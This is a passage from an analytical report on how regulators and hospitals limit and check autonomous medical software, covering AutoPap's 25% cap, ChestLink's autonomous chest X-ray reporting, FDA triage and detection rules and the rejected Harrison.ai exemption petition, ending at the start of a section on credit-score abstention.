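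AutoPap began as a check on those technicians. FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) records its approval on September 29, 1995, to rescreen slides that a person had already passed as normal. Its maker, NeoPath, then asked to let the machine read slides first. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported that the advisory panel recommended against this in September 1996 and called for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with ordinary review. NeoPath came back in August 1997 with data from about 31,500 slides, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief*. On January 28, 1998, the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, and the FDA approved the new use on May 5. Japan had approved that use in March 1997.

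The approval lets AutoPap identify "up to 25%" of successfully processed slides as needing no further review. It must also select at least 15% of all successfully processed slides for a second manual review. Both numbers are in the device's approved indications, so NeoPath could not market the machine to clear a larger share without review unless it went back to the agency. If the machine failed to process 8% of slides, it could clear at most 23% of the total.

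The approval excludes slides that the laboratory designates as high risk, so they do not enter the calculation. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* lists the usual reasons for that designation, including an earlier abnormal result, HIV infection and bleeding after menopause. The exclusion makes the cap safer than it looks because it removes many of the women most likely to have a missed abnormality.

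NeoPath proposed the 25% figure. Its chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory managers, that the company had made a strategic decision "not to request the highest sort rate" it thought AutoPap could handle. Nelson said the company could demonstrate superiority at 25% and expected to win approval for higher rates as the software improved. The panel voted on the rate NeoPath requested, so the figure reflects what the company was confident of proving, not a judgement about how many missed abnormalities would be acceptable.

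The higher rates came slowly. When the FDA extended the approval to slides prepared from liquid samples, it kept both the 25% and the 15%, according to the approval text on PubAnnotation. Suppliers were still advertising 25% in 2011. In a feasibility study, researchers tested the machine with 70% of slides left unread, combining it with a guided second look at suspicious areas.

### The 15% and the federal rescreening rule

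Federal rules already require US laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the smears that their staff call negative, with some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk. A random tenth of the negatives will contain, on average, only a tenth of the missed abnormalities. AutoPap selects a larger group, 15%, based on how likely it estimates each slide is to be abnormal, so the second reading should find more missed abnormalities per slide.

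Accounts differ on which slides are subject to the 15% rescreening. The Dark Report describes rescreening 15% of the slides that AutoPap signs off and 15% of those that people read. The FDA's wording fits only the slides that people read, because a slide that needs no further review can't be due for a "second manual review". Under the FDA's wording, the extra readings check the technicians' work but give a laboratory no error data on the slides that AutoPap signed off. The federal 10% rule doesn't provide this data either, since it covers smears that qualified people have interpreted as negative.

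The second review also reduces the labour saved. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 slides, of which its staff would call 950 negative. Without AutoPap, it needs 1,000 first readings and 95 second readings. With AutoPap, it needs 750 first readings and about 150 second readings. The total falls by 18%, from 1,095 to 900.

### What the AutoPap trials measured

NeoPath's prospective study compared the laboratory's usual practice with AutoPap-assisted practice on the same slides. *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, in Oncology NEWS International, reports that the study included more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and that AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives. That is about a fifth fewer slides than the 31,500 in the application. Any of the missing slides that the machine failed to process would count as abstentions.

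The magazine's later article says that the computer helped catch 33% more abnormal cells, including two possible cancers, and reports a 16% improvement on false positives. The 33% more plausibly means that AutoPap reduced the number of misses by a third. If technicians find 75 of every 100 abnormal slides, that would raise the number to about 83, while finding 33% more would mean finding all of them, which no screening method does.

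The trial compared the whole process of AutoPap-assisted practice with the whole process of practice without it. Signing off a quarter of the slides unread can only increase the number of abnormal cases missed among them. Any gain must come from the other three quarters, where technicians used the machine's ranking as a guide and had a better-chosen set of slides to read twice. The trial could therefore show that AutoPap-assisted practice was better overall even if some abnormal slides were never read.

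*MAVARIC* (2011), a large British trial, found almost the reverse pattern. It tested two automated systems, including FocalPoint (the later name for AutoPap), on screening samples from Greater Manchester. The main outcome was the detection of moderate or severe precancerous changes, or cancer, confirmed by examining tissue. Automation-assisted reading was 6.3 percentage points less sensitive than manual reading, a relative drop of 8%. But FocalPoint's "No Further Review" category, if restricted to routine screening samples, would have missed fewer than 1% of these lesions.

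No Further Review, the step without a human reader, worked well, but people guided by the machine found fewer lesions than people working alone. The researchers thought automated reading in general was not justified, but that No Further Review deserved more consideration. However, women had further tests if either reading of their slide was abnormal, so the researchers' figure for No Further Review would usually leave out a lesion that both readings missed.

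LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011) relays an announcement by the supplier Source BioScience that England's screening programme had approved No Further Review after the trial. England and Wales performed more than 3.6 million tests in 2009/10, a quarter of which would be about 900,000 slides. By the end of 2019, England was testing samples for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancer, and examining the cells only if the virus was present. This removed most of the clearly normal slides that the software was designed to find.

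Other cervical systems keep a person involved in every case. Hologic (2023) states that a technician or pathologist must examine the areas its ThinPrep Integrated Imager selects on every slide it screens. According to the FDA, Hologic's newer Genius system uses AI to help a person review digital images. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* calls an earlier ThinPrep imager the first widely adopted machine-learning device for primary Pap screening. Laboratories may have preferred a machine that shortened every reading over one that eliminated at most a quarter of them.

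### ChestLink and European law

ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray if it finds with high confidence that nothing in the image needs action. No radiologist reads those X-rays, and the rest go to a radiologist as usual. *Oxipit Obtains CE Mark for Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application* (FDAnews, April 2022) reported that ChestLink had received a CE mark, the certification it needs for sale in the European Union.

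The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic devices to provide "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose" and requires manufacturers to state the limits of accuracy, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for products like these. ChestLink is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, for which the manufacturer submits its evidence to a notified body, a certification organisation that a national government designates and the manufacturer pays. Oxipit therefore chose the sensitivity target, and a notified body accepted the evidence for the product. The Regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so outsiders have less to examine than they do for IDx-DR.

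Oxipit's published sensitivity figures vary. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* gives 99% over more than 500,000 films in pilots, with no clinically relevant errors. Sectra's *Oxipit*, a page in an online marketplace for imaging software, gives 99.9%. The software would miss ten of every 1,000 abnormal films at 99% sensitivity and one at 99.9%. Oxipit's chief executive, Gediminas Peksys, told DOTmed that the 99% metric had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors". The software may still have made errors that somebody judged irrelevant, so the result depends on who made that judgement.

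*First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes two stages that each hospital goes through before ChestLink reports alone. The software first analyses the hospital's old X-rays to show how many it could sign off there. It then writes reports that Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists check. After that, it reports autonomously, with daily summaries of what it has signed off. This order is sensible because studies in two Nordic countries show how much the results depend on the hospital.

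### The same software in Oulu and Copenhagen

Oxipit (2022) publicized a Finnish study of 10,000 films from primary care patients in Oulu. After excluding some films, the researchers analysed 9,579 and found a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran ChestLink on films from 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region, where illness was much more common.

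| | Oulu | Copenhagen region |
|---|---|---|
| Films analysed | 9,579 | 1,529 |
| Normal films | 4,644 (48%) | 429 (28%) |
| Sensitivity | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Specificity | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| Films the software would close | 1,701 (17.8%) | 130 (8.5%) |
| Of those, abnormal | 9 (0.5%) | 10 (7.7%) |

FDAnews repeats the company's claim that ChestLink can automate up to 40% of daily reporting. In these studies, coverage was less than half that figure in Oulu and about a fifth of it around Copenhagen. Sensitivity was above 99% in both places, but of the films the software would have closed, about one in 190 was abnormal in Oulu, compared with one in 13 around Copenhagen (last row).

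Part of the difference between the Danish and Finnish figures comes from the reference standard. In Denmark, specialist chest radiologists reread the films. In Finland, two radiologists reread only the films that the software classified as normal and the original report classified as abnormal, so the study didn't count findings that both had missed. The Danish figure also looks less alarming because the hospitals' original reports identified only 72% of the abnormal films, while the software identified 99%. Of 617 films with critical findings, the software would have signed off one as normal.

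In a second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues adapted another company's software and tested several cut-offs on films from 1,961 patients, 730 of whom had unremarkable films. The numbers of missed films below are calculated from the stated sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Normal films closed | Abnormal films closed |
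|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | about 1 of 1,231 |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | about 12 of 1,231 |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | about 25 of 1,231 |

Lowering the target from 99.9% to 99% lets the software sign off 165 more normal films but adds about 11 misses, which is 15 readings saved per miss. Lowering it further to 98% saves only about three readings per additional miss. A hospital would prefer 98% only if it considered a missed abnormality no worse than about three unnecessary readings. The researchers also found that the software's mistakes were, on average, clinically more serious than those in radiologists' reports, so counting misses understates the software's harm relative to that of radiologists.

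Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and still offers ChestLink, which clears high-confidence normal films from the radiologist's worklist, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that issues reports on normal breast screening examinations in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. The patient mix in breast screening is very different from that in hospital chest X-rays, since fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer at a typical screening round. In the United States, Aidoc's comparable chest X-ray tool drafts preliminary reports. Its breakthrough device designation can speed up review but does not authorize sale, according to Imaging Technology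 News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

### 10,000 films under each kind of limit

Suppose two hospitals each send 10,000 films to software with the Oulu figures of 99.8% sensitivity and 36.4% specificity. At the first hospital, 80% of the films are normal, and at the second, 30% are.

| | 80% normal | 30% normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal films closed | 2,912 | 1,092 |
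| Abnormal films closed | 4 | 14 |
| Coverage | 29.2% | 11.1% |
| Share of closed films that are abnormal | 0.14% | 1.3% |

The second hospital saves less than half as much work and has more than three times as many misses. A film the software closes there is about nine times as likely to be abnormal. Both hospitals meet the same sensitivity target, so a regulator who looked only at sensitivity would see no difference between them. This comparison overstates the software's performance, because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant, while both were lower around Copenhagen than in Oulu.

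A 25% cap, like AutoPap's, would let the software close only 2,500 films at the first hospital instead of 2,916. Radiologists would read the other 416 and catch at most four more abnormal ones. At the second hospital, the cap would change nothing because the software already closes well under 25% of films. So when the software works properly, a cap reduces the work saved where closing films is safest, without adding protection where it is riskiest.

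The argument for a cap is that it limits the harm when the software stops working properly. Suppose an update or a new X-ray machine makes it treat every film as normal. Without a cap, it closes all 10,000 films at each hospital, including 2,000 abnormal ones at the first and 7,000 at the second. If it can close only a quarter of the films, that quarter is now effectively random and includes about 500 abnormal films at the first hospital and 1,750 at the second. This is still serious harm, but radiologists continue to read the other three quarters and are likely to notice something odd in them.

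A cap protects much less against narrow faults. If the software stopped recognizing one uncommon condition, such as a small collapsed lung, and scored those films as normal, all of them could easily fit within the quarter it is allowed to sign off. AutoPap's exclusion of high-risk slides addresses this problem better than its cap does, because the software can't sign off those slides whatever their score.

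A cap on the share of cases the software closes can hide a fault. Without a cap, if a hospital's coverage jumped from 29% to 100%, ChestLink's daily summaries would show the jump before anyone had reread a film. If the software always stops at 25%, the daily figure stays at 25% despite the fault. A deployer using a cap should therefore also record how many cases the software would have closed without it.

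Neither kind of limit controls the share of closed films that are abnormal, which is probably what a patient with a closed film cares about most. A regulator could limit that share directly, say to 0.5%. The first hospital would meet this limit, but the second would have to use a stricter cut-off or stop autonomous reporting. Each hospital would need its own evidence, which would be hard to collect because nobody reads the closed films.

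### Checking cases that nobody reads

A radiologist who reads every film will notice disagreements with the software. Autonomous reporting removes that check, so misses can go unnoticed, as they can with IDx-DR. Even when a missed tumour causes symptoms a year later, doctors may not connect it to the original X-ray.

People can check the closed cases by reading a random sample of them. A trial of a rival Pap slide imager did something similar for slides that were negative on both the machine-assisted and the manual reading. According to the product manual on manuals.online, experts reviewed a random 5% of these 8,550 slides, or 428, and found three with atypical cells of the mildest category. That rate suggests about 60 abnormal slides among the 8,550, though with only three found, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 170. Without the sample, the trial would have counted these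 abnormal slides as correctly read, so it used the estimate to correct its counts of true positives and negatives.

Sampling works well for finding large faults. At the hospital with 80% normal films, checking 5% of the closed films means reading 146, a small number compared with the 2,916 readings saved. If a fault raised the abnormal share of closed films to 5%, the sample would contain at least one abnormal film more than 99.9% of the time. If the share rose only to 1%, seven times the usual rate, the sample would contain at least one about 77% of the time.

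Confirming that the software performs as claimed is much harder. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.14% of closed films are abnormal requires more than 2,100 readings with no abnormalities, nearly three quarters of the films the software closed. A more realistic 300 clean readings would show only that the share is below 1%. That allows up to 29 misses among the hospital's 2,000 abnormal films, or a sensitivity of about 98.5%, well short of 99.8%. Hospitals could pool their samples to set a tighter limit, but they would need to keep each site's results separate enough to notice if one differed from the others.

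The check also has to account for the readers' own errors. FDA guidance on cervical cytology devices says of such diagnoses that "Some degree of subjectivity is unavoidable". If a single radiologist finds 72% of abnormal films, as in the original Danish reports, a sample read once will understate the software's misses by more than a quarter. Two independent readers would help. Mixing the sampled films into the ordinary worklist would also help, because someone who knows that the software has already called a film normal may look at it less carefully.

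A numerical standard for rechecking negative smears can be too weak. *Performance of a Full-Coverage Cervical Cancer Screening Program* describes a Chinese programme that used AI to help read smears and had experts reassess 170 cytology slides. The minimum score in the quality handbook for the recheck of negative smears was 95%, and the programme scored 100%. But if 4% of all smears are abnormal, software that called every smear negative would be right 96% of the time and would pass. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, which covered 0.7 million women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI called normal. Judging that figure also requires knowing how many smears were abnormal.

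Follow-up provides a second source of error data. When a woman has a high-grade lesion or cancer, US rules require the laboratory to re-examine any negative smears it still holds from her previous five years. A person therefore reviews AutoPap's most serious misses, but only after the disease has progressed. A hospital could do the same for chest X-rays by checking the earlier films that software signed off whenever a patient is diagnosed with lung cancer.

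European law lets manufacturers choose how to monitor their devices after sale. The Medical Device Regulation requires a monitoring plan for each device, including "threshold values" for reassessing whether its benefits still outweigh its risks, but the manufacturer sets those values. Class IIb devices also need a safety report at least once a year. The manufacturer must report serious incidents to the authorities, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but the Regulation does not specifically require anyone to read a sample of the X-rays that the software has signed off as normal.

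## Radiology triage and detection software at the US Food and Drug Administration

ChestLink would not fit the FDA's main categories for radiology AI, which are designed for settings where a clinician reads every scan. Software in these categories alerts staff to urgent scans, marks areas that may be abnormal, or gives an opinion on whether a lesion looks like cancer. The radiologist still has a chance to correct its mistakes. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

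### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition of the rules, puts X-ray film in class I, where only general requirements such as registration and truthful labelling apply. A lamp that shines light through the breast to look for cancer is in class III, where the maker needs premarket approval. Triage, detection and diagnosis software is in class II, where devices must meet the general requirements and "special controls", which are binding requirements that the FDA writes for a specific type of device.

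Most of this software reaches the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

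Innolitics' *CuraRad-ICH* reproduces the clearance letter and summary for a typical product, CuraCloud's CuraRad-ICH, which looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. CuraCloud compared it with Accipiolx, an earlier product for the same purpose. The two used different algorithms, but CuraCloud argued that this raised no new questions because the main question was still how accurately each one found bleeding. The summary gives no accuracy figures for Accipiolx, so outside readers can't check whether the new product is as accurate. The FDA cleared CuraRad-ICH in April 2020, after 248 days.

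### What the triage rule asks for

The rule for triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080, covers products that notify clinicians of time-sensitive scans. The software may not point to a location in the image or remove a scan from the reading queue. The company must show that its product provides "effective triage". The rule gives faster review of urgent scans as an example, so a company can propose a different measure. The label must state the accuracy of the underlying algorithm with confidence intervals and break the results down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. The rule sets no minimum for accuracy or time saved.

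It is easier to measure how quickly software sends an alert than how quickly someone reviews the scan. CuraCloud reported that its software took 43 seconds per scan on average and 301 seconds at most. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives 13.1 seconds for BriefCase, Aidoc's triage product for pneumothorax. These figures cover only the alert, but the benefit to the patient depends on how soon someone opens the scan.

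A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Aidoc tested BriefCase on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of which showed one. Sensitivity was 94.2% and specificity 90.8%, which works out as follows:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 131 | 44 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 436 | 444 |
| Total | 139 | 480 | 619 |

In this test, 22% of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and about 75% of the alerts were correct. If only 2% of the X-rays had shown one, about 17% of the alerts would have been correct. Similarly, CuraCloud reports in its summary that the positive predictive value would be 70% at 15% prevalence and 11.8% at 1%. For the study itself, where 55% of the scans showed bleeding, it reports 89.1%, but the sensitivity and specificity in the same document imply about 94%. The 89.1% matches the negative predictive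 value, so it may be in the wrong place.

To see how these errors affect waiting times, suppose 100 chest X-rays are waiting, two of them show a pneumothorax, and a radiologist needs two minutes for each. Without software, the average wait is about 100 minutes. BriefCase would flag about 11 X-rays. If the radiologist reads those first, a flagged patient waits about ten minutes on average instead of 100. A patient whose pneumothorax the software misses waits roughly ten minutes longer than without the software, because the radiologist first reads about five flagged X-rays from further back in the queue.

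A miss by triage software is thus much less harmful than a miss by ChestLink, as long as radiologists read the unflagged X-rays as carefully as before. On these figures, software that caught only half of the cases would shorten the average wait for patients with a pneumothorax by about 40 minutes. A requirement for much higher sensitivity needs another justification, most plausibly the worry that clinicians will read scans less carefully when there is no alert.

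### Is there an 80% minimum?

Some clearance summaries reportedly use 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity as performance goals for triage software. The triage rule does not include these figures, so they can bind a company only through the study plan it brings to the FDA. CuraCloud's summary states that its results "met the pre-specified criteria for study success" but does not disclose the criteria. The results of cleared products do not reveal the goal either.

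| Triage product | Scans with and without the condition | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BriefCase, pneumothorax | 139 and 480 | 94.2% (89.9–97.8%) | 90.8% (88.1–93.1%) |
| Annalise, spinal compression fracture | 272 and 317 | 89.3% (85.7–93.0%) | 89.0% (85.8–92.1%) |
| CuraRad-ICH, bleeding in the skull | 213 and 175 | 90.6% (85.9–94.2%) | 93.1% (88.3–96.4%) |

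Every lower bound in the table exceeds 85%. This would be consistent with an FDA requirement that lower bounds exceed 80%, with a stricter goal, or with no common goal. The table also includes only successful applications, and a company that expected to fall short might never have applied.

A goal of 80% sensitivity is much stricter if it applies to the lower confidence bound rather than the measured result. BriefCase could have missed 27 of 139 pneumothoraces and still had a measured sensitivity above 80%. To keep the lower bound above 80%, it could have missed only about 18, for a measured sensitivity of 87%. It missed eight, so it would have passed either way.

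Setting the same minimum for sensitivity and specificity would also influence where developers put the cut-off for an alert. Annalise's sensitivity and specificity are almost identical, as one would expect if the developer chose a cut-off to meet the same minimum on both. A cut-off that makes the two equal is unlikely to be the best one for patients, because a missed fracture and a needless alert do different amounts of harm.

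An 80% floor doesn't apply to all radiology AI. RAPS lists Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, which helps doctors assess brain tissue on CT scans, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 97%. The FDA cleared it as a diagnosis aid, and companies must show how software in that category helps the doctors who use it.

### Testing the reader along with the software

The four rules for triage, detection and diagnosis software differ mainly in what the company has to prove.

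| Type of software | What it does | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (892.2080) | Notifies clinicians of urgent scans | Effective triage |
| Detection (892.2070) | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Readers perform better with it |
| Diagnosis (892.2060) | Assesses whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer | Readers perform better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Finds, locates and assesses fractures, lesions or other findings | Readers perform better with it |

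None of the four sets a numerical minimum. All of them require tests of the software on its own, but those tests cannot show how a radiologist will respond to it. A mark on an image can draw attention to a tumour that the radiologist would have overlooked. It can also waste the radiologist's time on a harmless shadow, or lead them to look less carefully at the unmarked areas.

Companies usually measure this with a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. For Chest-CAD, which marks suspicious regions on chest X-rays, 24 clinicians read 238 cases both ways. The company had also tested the software alone on 20,000 X-rays, where it had a sensitivity of 90.8% and specificity of 88.7%. The reader study used far fewer cases because clinicians had to read each one. Brainomix's reader study had ten readers and 54 scans.

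Many reader studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* (2025), which draws on 26 clearances, describes a study of 244 cases in which radiologists' AUC for abnormalities of the aorta rose significantly when they used the software. A hospital can't tell from a higher AUC how many cases its radiologists will miss, because that depends on the cut-off each of them uses.

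According to the same guide, diagnosis software faces stricter tests than detection software because its diagnosis can influence whether a patient has a biopsy or surgery. The reference standard often has to be stronger too. For detection, a consensus of radiologists can establish that an abnormality is visible. Determining whether it is cancer may require a tissue sample or a year or two of further scans.

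FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives non-binding advice on reader studies for detection software. It says results may depend on when the clinician sees the software's marks and on their appearance and number, so the same algorithm could do well in one product and badly in another. It lists trials in ordinary clinical use as an option but says they may be impractical for rare diseases because they need so many patients. It recommends that companies ask the agency to review their protocols before starting a study. Companies and the agency probably settle performance goals at that stage, before anything is public.

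The rules require doctors to perform better with the software than without it, but don't specify how much better. In the Danish study of ChestLink, the hospitals' original reports identified 72% of abnormal X-rays. Software that raised such a figure to 75% could meet the requirement if the study were large enough to rule out chance, though a quarter of abnormal X-rays would still go unreported. The advantage for the regulator is that the test measures the judgement of a doctor using the software, which is what patients actually get.

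### Scans the software cannot process

The triage rule requires the label to state what input images the software needs and when it may fail, such as when image quality is poor, but does not explicitly require an abstention rate. In the published figures for BriefCase and CuraRad-ICH, the scans with and without the condition add up to the full test set, so every scan counted had a result. The totals don't show whether the software processed every scan or the company removed the failures beforehand.

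The two calculations that the FDA's statistical guidance suggests, with undecided cases as positives and then as negatives, show how much this could matter. Suppose BriefCase had failed on 20 further X-rays, five of them with a pneumothorax:

| The 20 unprocessed X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 131 of 139 (94.2%) | 436 of 480 (90.8%) |
| Counted as flagged | 136 of 144 (94.4%) | 436 of 495 (88.1%) |
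| Counted as not flagged | 131 of 144 (91.0%) | 451 of 495 (91.1%) |

The last row is the realistic one for triage. An X-ray that the software can't process keeps its place in the queue, just like one it classified as normal. With the retinal scanner, by contrast, a failed photograph should lead to a retest or a referral. Triage software therefore needs to notify staff when it fails. Otherwise they may take the absence of an alert as mild reassurance about an X-ray that the software never analysed.

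### Checks after clearance

In its clearance letter for CuraRad-ICH, the FDA reminds the manufacturer that it must report adverse events. A company that finds a fault may also have to recall its product, which for software often means correcting it at the hospitals that use it. Both reporting and recalls depend on someone connecting harm to the software. If a patient with a bleed waits an extra half hour because no alert arrived, staff may attribute the delay to a busy night.

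Performance can also decline without any change to the software, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Engineers call this drift, and it is unusually easy to monitor in triage software because radiologists read every scan and a hospital can compare their reports with the alerts. A hospital that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, 2% of them with a pneumothorax, would have about 60 such cases in three months. BriefCase should miss three or four of them. If its sensitivity had fallen to 85%, it would miss about nine, enough to warrant an investigation. The special controls for triage software don't require anyone to count missed cases. In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use.

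After an update, the version in use may no longer be the one the FDA reviewed. A predetermined change control plan lets a company describe future modifications and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make those changes without a new 510(k). In June 2026, the FDA (2026) published a classification for machine-learning software that takes measurements from scans and has such a plan. The company must validate each modification against the performance requirements in its plan, and the label must include a version history and a summary of current performance.

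Unlike a one-off study, a plan of this kind can turn a numerical goal into a continuing obligation. But the company proposes the numbers, and the classification sets no minimum. The classification covers tasks such as outlining organs and locating landmarks, not triage or cancer detection, although the FDA encourages makers of triage and detection products to use change control plans as well.

### Harrison.ai's petition

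In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt much of this software from the 510(k) requirement. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) announced the petition in the Federal Register on December 29. The petition covered all four types in the table of rules above. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with at least one cleared product of this kind could launch similar ones without a new 510(k), according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In return, the manufacturer would accept conditions on monitoring, transparency and user training.

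The request had some precedent, since the FDA already exempts many class II radiology devices from 510(k), including X-ray tables and film cassettes. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the petition's argument that the agency had granted partial exemptions in 2018 and could make monitoring after sale a special control. According to the petition, the existing controls for detection and diagnosis software were largely the same.

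Harrison.ai argued more broadly that review keeps useful software from patients. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. It says AI assists with around 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far below the share in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and blames regulation for the gap. The comparison alone can't establish this, since hospitals may also limit their use of AI because of cost, payment rules or doubts about the benefit.

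The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would go well beyond small updates and let entirely new products, including ones with novel architectures, into clinics without review. It added that developers had trained most imaging models only on retrospective data. The petition drew more than 45 comments by the February 2026 deadline, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, and Carey reports that most opposed it.

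The FDA refused in a letter dated April 1, 2026. It argued mainly that one clearance shows little about a company's next product, because a different disease needs different data, expertise and reference standards. As evidence, it cited its own records for one product code. Over several years, it had placed a hold on every application that eventually succeeded, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a cleared product.

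This is good evidence that experienced companies often submit inadequate studies, but weaker evidence that their software was unsafe. The FDA can put a submission on hold because of a test's method as well as a bad result, and it later cleared all of these products. Still, if the flaws were in the studies, nobody could have been sure how accurate the software was until the companies fixed those flaws.

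The agency also rejected the idea that radiologists would readily notice when software got worse, because the true diagnosis is often unknown when they read the scan. After a screening mammogram, for example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether the software flagged a real cancer or a harmless lesion. The petition relied on monitoring plans that each manufacturer would match to its own assessment of the risk, but it gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans.

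The FDA confirmed the refusal in a final order on September 17, according to *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese news article based on PYMNTS's *FDA Keeps Radiology AI Revenue Tied to Premarket Clearance* (2026). The agency concluded that neither the petition nor the comments had shown premarket review to be unnecessary.

The lack of numerical minimums strengthens the FDA's position. If the rules set a minimum accuracy for triage software, a company could test its product against it and an auditor could check the result later. Instead, the special controls require evidence, and the FDA decides in each review whether the results are good enough. A company exempt from review would still have had to run the tests, but it would have judged the results itself. A future petition would be more persuasive if it proposed minimum results and an independent test set.

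### Software that drafts the report

Building software on a new architecture does not by itself require a new kind of test. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth product that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The product runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but it went through the ordinary 510(k) process. Its output is a set of marks, which a company can test in the usual ways.

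Drafted reports are harder to test. Aidoc's report-drafting tool, First Read, also runs on a foundation model and received its Breakthrough designation in June 2026. Harrison.ai received the same designation in November for software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier images and the patient's history. A radiologist reviews, edits and approves each draft. The FDA has not cleared Harrison.ai's product, which is for investigational use only.

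Sensitivity and specificity work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. A radiology report contains many statements, some of which have no simple opposite. It may correctly mention a nodule but place it in the wrong lung, give the wrong size, or describe it as unchanged when it has grown. A test that checks only whether the report mentions a nodule would miss all three errors. Specificity is even harder to define, because nobody can list everything a report could wrongly include.

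Abstention also becomes difficult to count. A draft may omit a finding because the software classified it as absent or because it could not classify it. The draft may also hedge, for example with "a small fracture cannot be excluded." A developer could reduce outright errors by having the software hedge more often, much as a classifier can make fewer errors by abstaining more, but the radiologist would then have to resolve each hedge. An error rate for draft reports would need a rule for scoring hedges.

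According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, draft reports cut radiologists' reporting time by 49% in a pilot study (95% interval, 43% to 54%). In a separate internal test on 14 kinds of finding that call for action, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The 63% covers only abnormalities the radiologist missed, so it is not the drafts' overall sensitivity. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 900 of 1,000 abnormalities. The drafts would contain 63 of the other 100. But if they also omitted 90 of the 900, and the radiologist trusted the drafts enough to overlook 30 of those, the net gain would be at most 33. The time saving is also ambiguous, since radiologists may be typing less or looking less closely. A reader study could separate these effects by comparing the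 final signed reports with a strong reference standard and grading each error by its likely harm to the patient.

Federal health officials are considering a "competency" approach to medical devices that use generative AI, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

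## Credit scores and the people who cannot be scored

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall behind on a loan. US scoring companies calculate it from files kept by three credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion. If a file contains too little information, the software returns no score. This is an abstention, like the retinal scanner's "insufficient image quality" result, but the applicant can't fix it by simply trying again. US law does not generally require the lender to refer the application to a person.

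The scoring companies set the rules for abstaining. Fair Isaac Corporation, which makes the FICO score, requires at least one account that is six months old and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months, according to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?* One account can meet both conditions. VantageScore, which the three credit bureaus created together, is less strict. It says it can score three groups that conventional models can't: people whose accounts are all less than six months old, people whose files have had no update for six months, and people who have no accounts, only debt collections or public records.

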